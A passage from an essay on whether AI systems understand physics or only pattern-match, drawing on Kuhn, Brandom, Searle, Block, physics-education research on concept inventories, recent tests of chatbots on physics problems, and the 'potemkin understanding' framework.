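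Matching a new problem to an old one, as critics accuse language models of doing, is compatible with understanding if the solver responds to the right similarities. Bernoulli matched a tank of water to a pendulum, which looks nothing like it, using the relation that makes the answer right. A solver could also notice where the likeness fails. Cold honey would leave the tank more slowly than the formula predicts, because friction would use up much of the motion. Pattern-matching in the bad sense means responding to the wrong similarities, as when someone treats a λx³ term like a −Fx term.

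Kuhn thinks that often nobody can fully state which similarities those are, so asking the solver may not tell us. In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, he describes a boy, Johnny, whose father teaches him to tell swans, geese and ducks apart at a zoo by pointing at birds and correcting his mistakes. By the end of the afternoon, Johnny can tell them apart as well as his father can, but he may be unable to give a single criterion for being a swan. Kuhn was trying to model this kind of learning on a computer. His program transformed each input into a point in a space where distance measured dissimilarity, and a machine could work out the transformation if it was told which inputs belonged together. Image classifiers now learn in broadly this way.

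So an inability to state the rule doesn't show that a solver lacks the relevant grasp. But Kuhn also gives a reason to doubt that examiners can work out a solver's method from its answers. He imagines a philosopher who tries to work out the rules that a group of physicists follow and finds two sets that fit everything the group has done. In one, resistance is by definition voltage divided by current, so Ohm's law can't be false. In the other, resistance is whatever a Wheatstone bridge measures (a circuit that compares an unknown resistance with known ones), so Ohm's law is a claim about nature. Then someone applies a higher voltage than anyone has tried, and the ratio of voltage to current begins to change. Under the first set of rules, the resistance has changed, while under the second, Ohm's law has failed. An examiner is in the philosopher's position, because methods that agree on every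 past exercise may disagree on the next one.

Kuhn does not claim that a sense of similarity is all there is to knowing a theory. He says that people rely on more general statements than Johnny does for most of their knowledge. *Kuhnian Puzzle Solving and Schema Theory* describes his early work as a forerunner of AI programs that adapt stored solutions to new problems, and it also calls his notion of an exemplar ambiguous. Kuhn writes both about storing solved problems and about learning what they have in common, and which of these a learner has done matters a great deal to an examiner.

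### Mastery as knowing what follows from what

Robert Brandom goes further than Kuhn and treats understanding as a practical skill of inference. Queloz and Beckmann quote his advice that a student of mathematics should not wait for an "inner light" to go on, but should practise the moves until he has mastered them. These moves are inferences. On Brandom's (2018) account, understanding what someone says means knowing what it commits them to, what would entitle them to say it, and what it is incompatible with. *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* sets out the underlying theory of meaning, which identifies a concept's content with its role in reasoning.

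Anyone who claims that a pendulum's period does not depend on the mass of its bob is committed to saying that a wooden bob and a lead bob of the same size will keep the same time, apart from air resistance. They are entitled to the claim because m appears on both sides of the pendulum equation and cancels. The claim is incompatible with a pendulum clock that runs fast in a vacuum when fitted with a heavier bob. A student who has memorised the claim but would accept that such a clock could exist has not understood it.

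This standard is demanding. The m on the left of the equation measures how strongly gravity pulls on the bob, and the m on the right measures how hard the bob is to accelerate. They cancel only because they are equal, so full mastery would include knowing how pendulums would behave if the two differed, which few pendulum exercises test.

Queloz and Beckmann point out that competence need not come from understanding. Achilles was reliably good at fighting, mostly because of his strength and reflexes. Their main objection is that people with the same record of success can differ in what they would do next. This counts against equating understanding with that record, but it counts less against Brandom, because mastery includes the moves a person would make if asked. Refuting Brandom requires two systems that would answer every possible question equally well, only one of which understands. Searle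 and Block each tried to describe such a pair.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked the idea that a computer can understand something simply by running the right program. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one such story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People can say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions it, and Schank's program could give answers of this kind. Searle then imagined doing the program's work himself:

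1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. Someone gives him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes.
3. A third batch arrives, with further rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call what he hands back answers.
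5. In time, the rules become so good, and he becomes so practised, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, equally well.

Searle understands the English stories but none of the Chinese ones. Yet in the Chinese case he does everything a computer running the program would do. He argues that if running the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it can't make a computer understand it either, since the computer has nothing he lacks.

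The "systems reply" is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that this system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

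This answer is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, then nothing going on inside him can. Something may be true of a process that a person carries out without being true of the person. A man who memorised a chess program and worked through it by hand might play at grandmaster strength without knowing that he was playing chess. Searle considers the suggestion that he would contain two subsystems, one for each language, and replies that the Chinese one would know only that "squoggle squoggle" follows "squiggle squiggle". He accuses his opponents of assuming that the system understands, but they can fairly reply that his description of the subsystem assumes that it doesn't.

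Searle also performs worse than a bilingual person in this version of the story. He can't say in English what the Chinese story was about, or pick out a hamburger when he sees the Chinese word for one. Some of the conviction that he doesn't understand may come from these failures, which his description of the exam leaves out.

In the "robot reply", the computer controls a robot with a camera and arms, which gives its symbols some of the connection with real hamburgers that they lacked before. Searle notes that anyone who makes this reply has already conceded that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes.

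Kuhn had described a similar gap. An outsider who hears physicists say "f = ma" and sees them do algebra with it learns very little about what the letters mean to them. Kuhn thought students close the gap by learning words together with examples of their use, and he allowed that they could do some of this with pencil and paper. Searle would presumably say that a person doing such exercises already understands the language they are written in.

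Whether or not Searle's Chinese room argument is right, it is of little use for judging a solver of physics problems, because it applies equally to every program. One program might look up memorised solutions while another derives them from Newton's laws and checks whether the laws apply. Searle would say that both understand "exactly nothing", but they would still differ greatly, and the follow-up questions about the oscillator are meant to detect that difference. The argument therefore does not support the particular charge that AI systems only match patterns.

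Searle agrees that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be rational to credit it with thoughts about the world, as long as nobody knew how it worked. But he claims that we would lose the reason to do so if we learned that a program produced the behaviour. He also accepts that machines can think, since he counts human beings as machines. He denies only that having the right program could by itself be enough for thought.

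### Understanding and the experience of understanding

Part of the dispute is about consciousness. To separate the two questions, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, imagine an open-source chatbot called Z. It does better than people on every test of language that anyone has devised or ever will, apparently without experiencing anything. They ask readers whether Z understands, and offer a definition for each answer:

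- A model functionally understands a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert.
- A model consciously understands a task if it functionally understands it and is also conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that model.

Goldstein and Stanovsky do not choose between these. They think people who argue about whether language models understand often use different definitions of understanding, and that the whole debate implicitly involves consciousness.

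Some doubts about machine understanding are certainly related to consciousness. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and Alan Turing quoted him in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Searle's original argument is about intentionality, the property that thoughts have of being about something, but in 2010 he described it as showing that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". But Brandom's and Kuhn's arguments concern skill and do not depend on what the skilled person feels. Block's argument is about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason, and does not involve consciousness. Goldstein and Stanovsky's claim is therefore too broad. One can doubt that a machine understands because of how it gets its answers, without having any view on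 whether it has experiences.

The definition of structural grasp also makes no reference to conscious experience. If Z had structural grasp of all of Newtonian mechanics, it would have everything a physicist needs to know about the theory, and whether Z was conscious would be a separate question.

Some philosophers would say that Z is impossible, because consciousness contributes to understanding and nothing could pass every test without it. If they are right, a good enough performance would also be evidence of consciousness. But no mechanics exam could establish that consciousness contributes to understanding in this way.

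### The machine that looks everything up

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block describes a machine that is easier to judge than the Chinese room because he says exactly how it works. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, so a large team of programmers could, in principle, list every one in which the second speaker's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by writing down what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, might say.

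Block imagines a machine that stores a list of sensible hour-long conversations. When a questioner types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, it finds those that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It can continue like this for an hour without saying anything stupid. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

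He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His play is brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability from it. A physics version of the machine would have a worked solution for every question an examiner could type, including every question about what would change if a premise changed. It would pass all the tests philosophers have proposed except those that involve examining its internal workings.

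Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, but he does not require every intelligent being to work as people do. He imagines Martians who converse as well as we do but whose minds work differently, and says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. His argument excludes only certain ways of producing answers.

### Why nobody could build the table

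A little arithmetic shows how large Block's list would have to be. Take questions of 100 characters, written with 30 symbols: the 26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks. There are 30 choices for each character, so the number of possible questions is

30¹⁰⁰ = 10^(100 × log₁₀ 30) ≈ 10^(100 × 1.477) ≈ 10¹⁴⁸.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one entry per atom would cover only about one question in 10⁶⁸. These questions are shorter than most textbook exercises.

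Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, however, and a machine could answer gibberish with a stock reply. Block uses a smaller number. He cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences and supposes, admittedly at random, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A table of 10¹⁵ single answers would be enormous but physically possible. Follow-up questions make the table impossible. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. If the machine stores just one reply to each remark, only the questioner's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, but that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰. Even six questions in a row, each of which can change the meaning of the next, give 10⁹⁰ possibilities, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

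Block knew that his lookup table was too large to build, but he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be logically possible. That seems right, and it means that perfect performance is not the same thing as understanding. But an examiner has to judge machines that exist, which have limited memories. A network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At ten bits an answer, it could store 1.6 × 10¹² answers, enough for about one in 625 of Block's 10¹⁵ sentences. If an examiner drew ten sentences at random, the chance that all ten would be in the table is about 10⁻²⁸. So a finite system that keeps answering new questions correctly can't be looking up every answer.

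Anyone who reasons this way concedes part of Block's point, because they rely on a fact about the system's inside, the size of its memory, as well as on its performance. Block makes the same reply to AI researchers who want to define intelligence as sensible behaviour produced without an explosive search. The concession makes little practical difference to an examiner, though, since the size of a memory is much easier to find out than how the system uses it.

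Goldstein and Stanovsky use a similar argument to defend the functional definition against Block. They say that a Z that relied on memory would fail somewhere, because it can store only finitely many texts while human language allows infinitely many. They add that a Z that relied on accidental correlations would also fail, because some question would break the correlation. This is true of Z, which is defined as never failing any test. But real systems have passed only the tests that people have given them, and those tests may not have included a question that would expose a reliance on memory or accidental correlations.

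Another problem with the functional definition is that it depends on how one describes the task. A pocket calculator functionally understands multiplication. If the task is to answer the exercises in one textbook, a file containing the answers functionally understands that too. If the task is to do everything an expert can do with Newtonian mechanics, including saying where it fails, the definition is much more plausible, but a high score on the exercises no longer shows that a system meets it. Goldstein and Stanovsky describe how AI researchers treated chess, then Go, and then certain language tests as measures of understanding, and dropped each one after machines mastered it. Critics often call this moving the goalposts. Researchers may also have discovered each time that the task was narrower than they had thought.

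The arithmetic that rules out a table of answers to every possible question doesn't rule out one for a small and familiar set. Suppose the world's physics and mathematics textbooks contain a million different exercises, and each solution takes 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters. All the solutions would take up 10¹⁰ bits, less than a thousandth of the trillion-parameter network's capacity, so a table for every textbook exercise would fit easily.

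Changing the numbers in an exercise rules out the lookup table but little else. A problem with five quantities, each given to three significant figures, has 900⁵ versions, or about 6 × 10¹⁴. No network could store them all separately, but one line of algebra can solve them all. Block foresaw something like this when he suggested that a more practical machine could combine a fairly small set of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks". He was thinking of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, about 200 lines long, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock question about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

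In physics problems, the tricks would be recipes that work for any set of numbers. A few thousand recipes would solve most of a textbook's exercises and take up very little memory. People can learn recipes too, and teachers have been trying for decades to detect when students rely on them.

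## Students who solve the problems without grasping the theory

Physics teachers have good evidence that students can solve problems by following a recipe. Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, collected some of it in 1991. He was satisfied with his lectures, and his students did well on problems he thought were difficult. Then he put two questions about electric circuits on the same midterm exam.

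One question was conceptual and concerned a circuit in which a battery lights three identical bulbs, A, B and C, in a single loop. Closing a switch gives the current a path around C that has no resistance. Students had to say what would happen to the brightness of each bulb, the current from the battery, the voltage across each bulb and the total power. When the switch closes, C goes out. If each bulb has resistance R, the total resistance falls from 3R to 2R, so the current rises by half and A and B get brighter. The other question was conventional, and students calculated a current and a voltage by setting up and solving equations.

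Most instructors would expect the bulb question to be easier than the calculation. The class averaged 4.9 out of 10 on the bulb question and 6.9 on the calculation. About 40% of the students got only the part about bulb C right. Mazur suggests they thought that the battery would supply the same current as before, and that this current would split between C and the switch. Students who reasoned this way would expect C to dim rather than go out, but they still got the points.

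These results limit how much a good mark on the calculation can show. Two thirds of the class scored at least 7 on the calculation, but only one third did on the bulb question, so at least half of the students who did well on the calculation did not do well on the bulbs. By Bayes' rule, a good mark on the calculation could at most double the odds that a student had done well on the bulbs. One pair of questions is limited evidence, and students could lose marks several times on the bulb question for a single misconception. But Mazur tried other pairs during the semester, and the students again did better on the conventional problems.

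In *Understanding or Memorization* (1996), Mazur complains that many students concentrate on solving problems and neglect the concepts, which reduces physics to a set of recipes. David Hammer interviewed a student he calls Liza who worked this way. When he asked why the acceleration in circular motion points inward, she said that the instructor had said so. When he asked if that made sense, she said she hadn't thought about it.

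Liza and a classmate, Ellen, had to say which of two balls would land first if thrown from the same height at the same speed, one horizontally and the other straight down. Liza wrote out equations of motion for both balls and eventually showed that the ball thrown down would. Ellen said this was obvious. Later in the course, though, Ellen's intuitions were often wrong, while Liza kept following the procedures and was more often right. Liza got a B+ and Ellen a B.

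### Simple questions about force

Mazur had already given his class a concept inventory, a multiple-choice test of a subject's basic ideas that requires little or no calculation. One student asked whether to answer the way Mazur had taught them or the way they really thought about these things.

Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992) wrote the best-known of these tests, the *Force Concept Inventory*. It has 29 questions about Newtonian mechanics, and its wrong options express beliefs that students hold before they study physics. In one question, a large truck collides head-on with a small car. The options include that the truck exerts the greater force, that only the truck exerts a force, that neither exerts a force and the car gets smashed because it is in the way, and that each exerts the same force on the other.

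The last answer is correct because, by Newton's third law, the car and the truck exert equal forces on each other. The car is damaged more because the same force accelerates a smaller mass more. If the truck is ten times as heavy, the car's acceleration is ten times the truck's. Students who think the truck exerts more force may have noticed the real difference in damage but explained it wrongly.

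Hestenes and colleagues report that most professors at first find the questions too trivial to be informative, and are then shocked by their students' scores. Guessing at random would give 20%. In regular physics courses at Arizona high schools, the average was 27% before the course and 48% after it. In the regular course at Arizona State University, the average rose from 52% to 63%, and the students of seven professors there finished with nearly the same average. Students in Harvard's regular course averaged 77% at the end.

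A score can also overstate a student's understanding. Interviews with 20 high-school students showed that those who had the relevant Newtonian concept rarely chose a wrong answer, but those without it fairly often chose the right answer for a wrong reason. Hestenes and colleagues therefore treat scores below about 80% as an upper limit on a student's understanding.

### The gap in graduate school

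Some of these misconceptions persist after a physics degree. Hestenes interviewed 16 students who were starting graduate mechanics, mainly about the questions they had missed. Only two showed a perfect understanding of all the concepts in the inventory. Three did not understand the third law, and two of those still believed that a moving object carries a kind of stored push that keeps it going.

He asked these three to draw the forces on two vehicles, one pushing the other, and then on the pair as a whole. They realized that if the vehicles exerted unequal forces on each other, the pair would speed up with no outside help. The students showed structural grasp in a small case, because they worked out what would follow if the law were false. All three could then correct their mistakes, so they seem to have already known the parts of the theory but not connected them.

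*Student understanding of quantum mechanics at the beginning of graduate instruction* (Singh, 2016) reports a survey of 202 first-year graduate students at seven universities and interviews with 15 graduate or advanced undergraduate students. Difficulties with the concepts were common at all the universities, often because students took an idea from one context and applied it where it does not hold. For example, if a particle in a harmonic oscillator is in a single energy level, the probability of finding it at any given place never changes. A student could easily assume that this is true of every state, but in a combination of two neighbouring levels, the particle's average position swings back and forth.

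Singh's students had not yet taken the graduate course. *Surveying students' understanding of quantum mechanics in one spatial dimension* (2016) reports on 226 students at ten universities, including 33 who had completed the first semester of the graduate course. The whole group averaged 45%, and the graduate students also did poorly. Two instructors of graduate courses had expected their students to know all the material. After seeing the results, they agreed that many of the students lacked the conceptual understanding the survey required, even though these students did well on the usual quantitative exams.

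### Whether practice helps

If exercises teach the theory, as Kuhn thought, students who have done more of them should understand it better. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, tested this on students in Korea, who estimated that they had each solved between 300 and 2,900 problems, about 1,500 on average. The students had little trouble with formulas and mathematics, but still had many of the well-known difficulties with basic mechanics. There was little correlation between the number of problems they had solved and their conceptual understanding.

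This is weaker evidence against practice than the title suggests. Few people can remember how many problems they have solved, and errors in the students' estimates would hide a correlation. Everyone in the group had also solved at least 300, so the comparison cannot show how much the first few hundred taught them. It does show that a student can do a very large number of exercises and keep the misconceptions.

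The way a course is taught seems to matter more. Hake, in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* (1998), compared 62 courses with 6,542 students, using the Force Concept Inventory or its predecessor. For each course he calculated the normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that the class achieved:

g = (average after − average before) / (100 − average before).

The 14 traditional courses, which relied on lectures, recipe-like labs and exams with routine problems, had an average gain of 0.23. The 48 courses in which students regularly discussed problems and got immediate feedback averaged 0.48. A class that started at 48%, the average for the university courses, would finish at about 60% with the lower gain and 73% with the higher one.

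Hake collected these results by asking instructors to send them in, and he acknowledges that this favours successful courses. His survey therefore cannot be used to estimate what the average course achieves. But instructors with good results had no reason to hide them, and none of the traditional courses had a gain above 0.30.

Some evidence also links skill at problems with understanding. Hake's results from a problem-solving test for 30 of the courses suggest that the interactive methods improved problem-solving too. Among Hestenes's 16 graduate students, the two who understood everything had near-perfect marks on every test and assignment, and the one with the worst misconceptions failed the course. None of this shows that practice produces understanding, since better understanding may instead make people good at problems. Hestenes and colleagues suspect that students who score below about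 60% on the inventory grasp the concepts too weakly to solve problems effectively.

Physicists have also disputed what the inventory measures. *What Does the Force Concept Inventory Actually Measure?* (Huffman and Heller, 1995) uses students' results to investigate this. Hake describes a disagreement over whether a high score shows that a student has a unified concept of force, though he says even the critics considered the inventory the best test available.

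The original results give some reason to doubt that concept tests reliably measure understanding. Students responded very differently to two questions about the same pair of vehicles, although Newton's third law gives the same answer to both. They also did much better on one of two questions about whether heavier objects fall faster, probably because it was closer to what most classes discuss. So familiarity helps on concept tests as well as on exercises, and a middling score may reflect a collection of separately learned facts. A low score is easier to interpret, since a student who answers that the truck exerts the greater force has misunderstood something important.

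### Which problems look alike

According to Kuhn, exercises mainly teach students to see which problems are alike. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) tested this ability directly in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*. They took 24 problems from an early edition of Halliday and Resnick's *Fundamentals of Physics*, the textbook that Bralin and Rebello later used to test AI systems, and typed each on a card. Eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course sorted the cards, without using pencil and paper, by how they would solve the problems.

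The undergraduates and the doctoral students both made between eight and nine piles on average, but they grouped the problems differently. All eight undergraduates grouped two problems about rotating disks together, and seven grouped two about blocks on slopes. Six of the eight doctoral students grouped two problems that looked nothing alike but could both be solved using conservation of energy.

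In a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the principles varied independently. Two of the problems were identical except for the final question, which called for a different principle. One novice sorted entirely by objects and wording. He or she labelled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because they mentioned energy, although they were mainly about momentum. A physics professor disagreed with the intended sorting on only one problem.

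Later accounts of the study overstate how sharply experts differ from novices. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer report in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* that attempts to replicate it often fail because the result depends heavily on which problems the researchers choose. Mason and Singh used some of the original problems in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* and got different results from Chi and colleagues. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* that similar surface features mislead experts too. They also found a link between judging similarity by principles and solving problems well, so sorting seems to measure something relevant, although it does not divide people neatly into two groups.

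### AI systems on the same tests

Language models do well on concept inventories. GPT-4, from 2023, scored over 80% on the Force Concept Inventory, and *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (2025) tested its successor, GPT-4o, on 54 inventories in 35 languages. But most of these tests have been online for years, so the models were probably trained on them. Hestenes and colleagues warned in 1992 that students could defeat the purpose of the Force Concept Inventory by memorising the answers.

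Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, tested chatbots with 21 new questions on relative motion that nobody had put online. They gave each model every question 30 times, as a picture of the page. The 267 first-year physics students who took the test averaged 62%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% and Gemini 3 Pro 89%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 73% with its reasoning mode off and about 85% with it on.

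One question was about a pendulum in free fall. Since its support falls too, gravity no longer pulls the bob back towards the bottom of its swing. Only 31% of the students got this right, but both Gemini models did every time, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning did in 60% of its attempts. This is good evidence that the models didn't simply recall the answers. The physics is standard, though, so they could still have learned from textbooks how such situations work out.

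The models also do well when they have to show their working. In *How Well Do AI Systems Solve AP Physics?*, Paul, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had three experts use the official guidelines to mark four AI systems' answers to free-response questions from American high-school exams. The average scores were between 82% and 92%, even though the models were already far from the best available. Donaldson and colleagues had models mark solutions as well as write them, and found that the models reliably recognised fully correct work but still had trouble giving the right partial credit for flawed reasoning. Marking solutions is close to the test that Strevens's account suggests, which is finding the fault in someone else's explanation, although deciding how many marks to deduct is a further skill.

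In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Kortemeyer (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking to sort 60 questions from his old final exams, with the same instructions that Chi and colleagues had used. The model grouped them under headings such as forces, energy and electromagnetic induction, and set aside one question with no physics in it. Kortemeyer concludes that it does not sort like a novice. That seems fair, but the headings are close to a textbook's table of contents, and a solver could often find the right one from the question's vocabulary. A harder test would use problems like those in the second study by Chi and colleagues, where the wording points to the wrong principle.

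Kortemeyer also tried a problem that he had used to study plug-and-chug. A 60 kg woman stands on a scale in an elevator that a cable pulls upward. If her mass is m, the total mass is M and the tension in the cable is T, the scale reads mT/M, or 645 newtons. In two further parts, the elevator is on the Moon with the same tension, and a toddler one fifth as heavy replaces the woman. The reading on the Moon is the same, because gravity accelerates the woman and the elevator equally and so does not press them together. The toddler's reading is 137 newtons, slightly more than a fifth of the woman's, because the total mass is also smaller. GPT-5 Thinking worked with symbols first, showed that gravity cancels and checked its result. But Kortemeyer published an article on the problem in 2016, so it may have been in the model's training data.

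In other tests, models look more like novices. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote problems for *PhySense* that experts can solve quickly by starting from a principle. The models they tested often failed to use the principle and gave long, opaque solutions. However, these models date from early 2025 or before.

*Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) examines embeddings, which turn a text into a point in a space where similar texts should lie close together, much as in Kuhn's program. Answers with similar wording ended up close together even when one was right and the other wrong. This does not show that a full language model makes the same mistake when it solves a problem, because the model does far more with a text than turn it into a point.

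### Whether their mistakes resemble students' mistakes

Early chatbots often made the same mistakes as students, as one would expect of systems trained on human writing. Recent ones mostly make different mistakes. Tufino and colleagues read all 1,890 responses, separated errors in describing the picture from errors in the physics, and found that most failures came from misreading the picture. On one question about adding velocities, 84% of the students were right, while GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off, misread the picture and answered wrongly all 30 times. Paul and colleagues also found misread diagrams, but some of the other errors were ones that physics students commonly make, such as getting the direction of a vector wrong or misapplying the right-hand rule.

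Tufino and colleagues also point out that a model's wrong answers tend to fall on a single option, while students' wrong answers are more spread out. This difference may be weak evidence about how models reason, because asking one model the same question 30 times is more like asking one student 30 times than asking 30 students. One student with a firm misconception would also keep choosing the same option.

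Wording can mislead both students and AI models. The English version of one question used the word "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity. GPT-5.2 got it wrong in 97% of its attempts, while 87% of the students, who had the Italian version, got it right. With "attached" instead, the model was right 80% of the time. One of the two best students in Hestenes's interviews had missed several questions because of poor English.

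The results for people do not carry over directly to AI systems. Mazur's students could do the calculation but not the conceptual question about light bulbs, while recent models do well on both kinds of question, at least on tests like these. But the wrong options in a concept inventory are designed to catch people misled by everyday experience. A system without that experience may misunderstand force in a way that none of the options would reveal.

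Good marks on exercises are an imperfect sign of understanding even in the students the exercises were written for. Teachers could accept this because they also talked to their students. Hestenes needed only a few questions about two vehicles to see what his graduate students had missed. Anyone who takes an AI system's textbook score as proof of understanding relies on an inference that often fails for students, without knowing whether it fails more or less often for machines.

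## Defining a concept correctly and then misapplying it

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could state the triangle inequality, the rule that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. When researchers asked it for a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it answered 4. But 2 and 4 add up to only 6, which is less than 7. Any length between 5 and 9 would have worked.

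In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) report this and many similar failures, which they call potemkins, after the Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them. They argue that exams written for people may not show whether a language model understands a concept, because the model could misunderstand it in ways that no person does.

### Why a few questions can be enough for people

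Teachers can't check every use a student might make of a concept, so they ask a few questions and infer the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues think this works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of systematic ways. For example, a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. A student who thinks the middle line has eight will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one haiku is enough to reveal the mistake.

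To make this precise, they let X be the set of all strings (pieces of text) that are relevant to a concept. An interpretation is a function f that gives each string a 1 if it counts as a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it doesn't. Exactly one interpretation is correct, and they write it f\*. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a person might have, and F_l every interpretation that a language model might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings for which the following holds:

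if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

In other words, no person who misunderstands the concept would get everything in S right.

In an invented example, people can misunderstand Newton's third law in only two ways. They may think that the heavier object exerts more force, or that the object doing the pushing does. Each of the table's three columns stands for a true statement that the two vehicles exert equal forces.

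| Interpretation | Truck and car collide head-on, masses in kilograms | Car pushes an identical car | Truck and car collide head-on, masses in pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces are always equal (f\*) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The heavier object pushes harder | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The object doing the pushing pushes harder | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forces are equal unless the masses are in pounds | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two statements form a keystone set for people, because a person with either of the two human misunderstandings gets one of them wrong. Neither statement is enough on its own. No person has the interpretation in the last row, but a machine might, and it would then get the first two statements right and the third wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues define a model as having potemkin understanding if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in a keystone set but f ≠ f\*. They call each x on which f and f\* differ a potemkin.

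It follows directly that keystone sets are a valid test for language models if F_l = F_h, which is their main result. This condition is stronger than necessary, because the test would also be valid if models misunderstood concepts only in some of the ways that people do. But some restriction on F_l is necessary. If a machine could have any interpretation, correct answers on an exam that left out 20 strings would be compatible with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) interpretations, all but one of them wrong. Every exam therefore depends on an assumption about how the candidates might misunderstand the material. Physics teachers have spent decades finding out what mistakes students make, but nobody has a comparable list for language models.

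The definition is also very strict because it treats an interpretation as fixed, so one careless slip makes f differ from f\*. A physicist who understands the third law will still occasionally get a question about it wrong, and a language model's answers vary from run to run. A single potemkin is therefore weak evidence of misunderstanding. We also need to know how often potemkins occur and whether people who pass the same keystone questions make as many mistakes.

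### What a pass is worth

A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. The keystone framework describes the possibility that an exam has high construct validity for people but low validity for machines. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, warns that a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

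In one item from the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older test of common sense, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The model has to say whether "it" is the tree or the roof. People use what they know about trees and roofs, but a model could also get the answer because "roof" and "repaired" often occur together in text. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes how Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested this by changing the sentences into nonsense that people could not be expected to answer. A model called RoBERTa was still right at least 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. So the test was partly measuring word association.

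A score with low construct validity can still be informative. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample of the same kind. They dispute the inference that it will do as well when it has to use the same concepts in other ways.

Some invented numbers show how much that step depends on who is taking the exam. Suppose a student is as likely as not to understand a subject, and that the exam passes 95% of students who understand it and 10% of those who don't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a student who passed understands the subject is

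(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.90.

Now suppose that language models take the same exam, and that those without understanding pass 80% of the time because they have learned from so many similar papers. For a model that started with the same even odds, a pass gives

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) ≈ 0.54.

The questions and the pass mark are the same, but an examiner can now learn almost nothing from a pass. A second test could help. If 90% of the models that understood the subject passed it, and only 20% of those that had passed the exam without understanding did, a model that passed both tests would have an 84% chance of understanding the subject. The second test would have to require something that models can't easily pick up from past papers. Using a concept in a new case is a natural candidate.

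### Seven models and 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones, assuming that a person who can clearly define a haiku knows what a haiku is. They tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers marked 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct.

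The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. In classification, they said whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, they produced an instance under extra constraints, such as a mixed-strategy equilibrium in which one player chooses each action with a given probability. In editing, they changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. For example, GPT-4o had to complete a haiku's first line, which ended in "man". It had correctly described the syllable pattern but filled the gap with "Old", which makes a line of two syllables instead of five.

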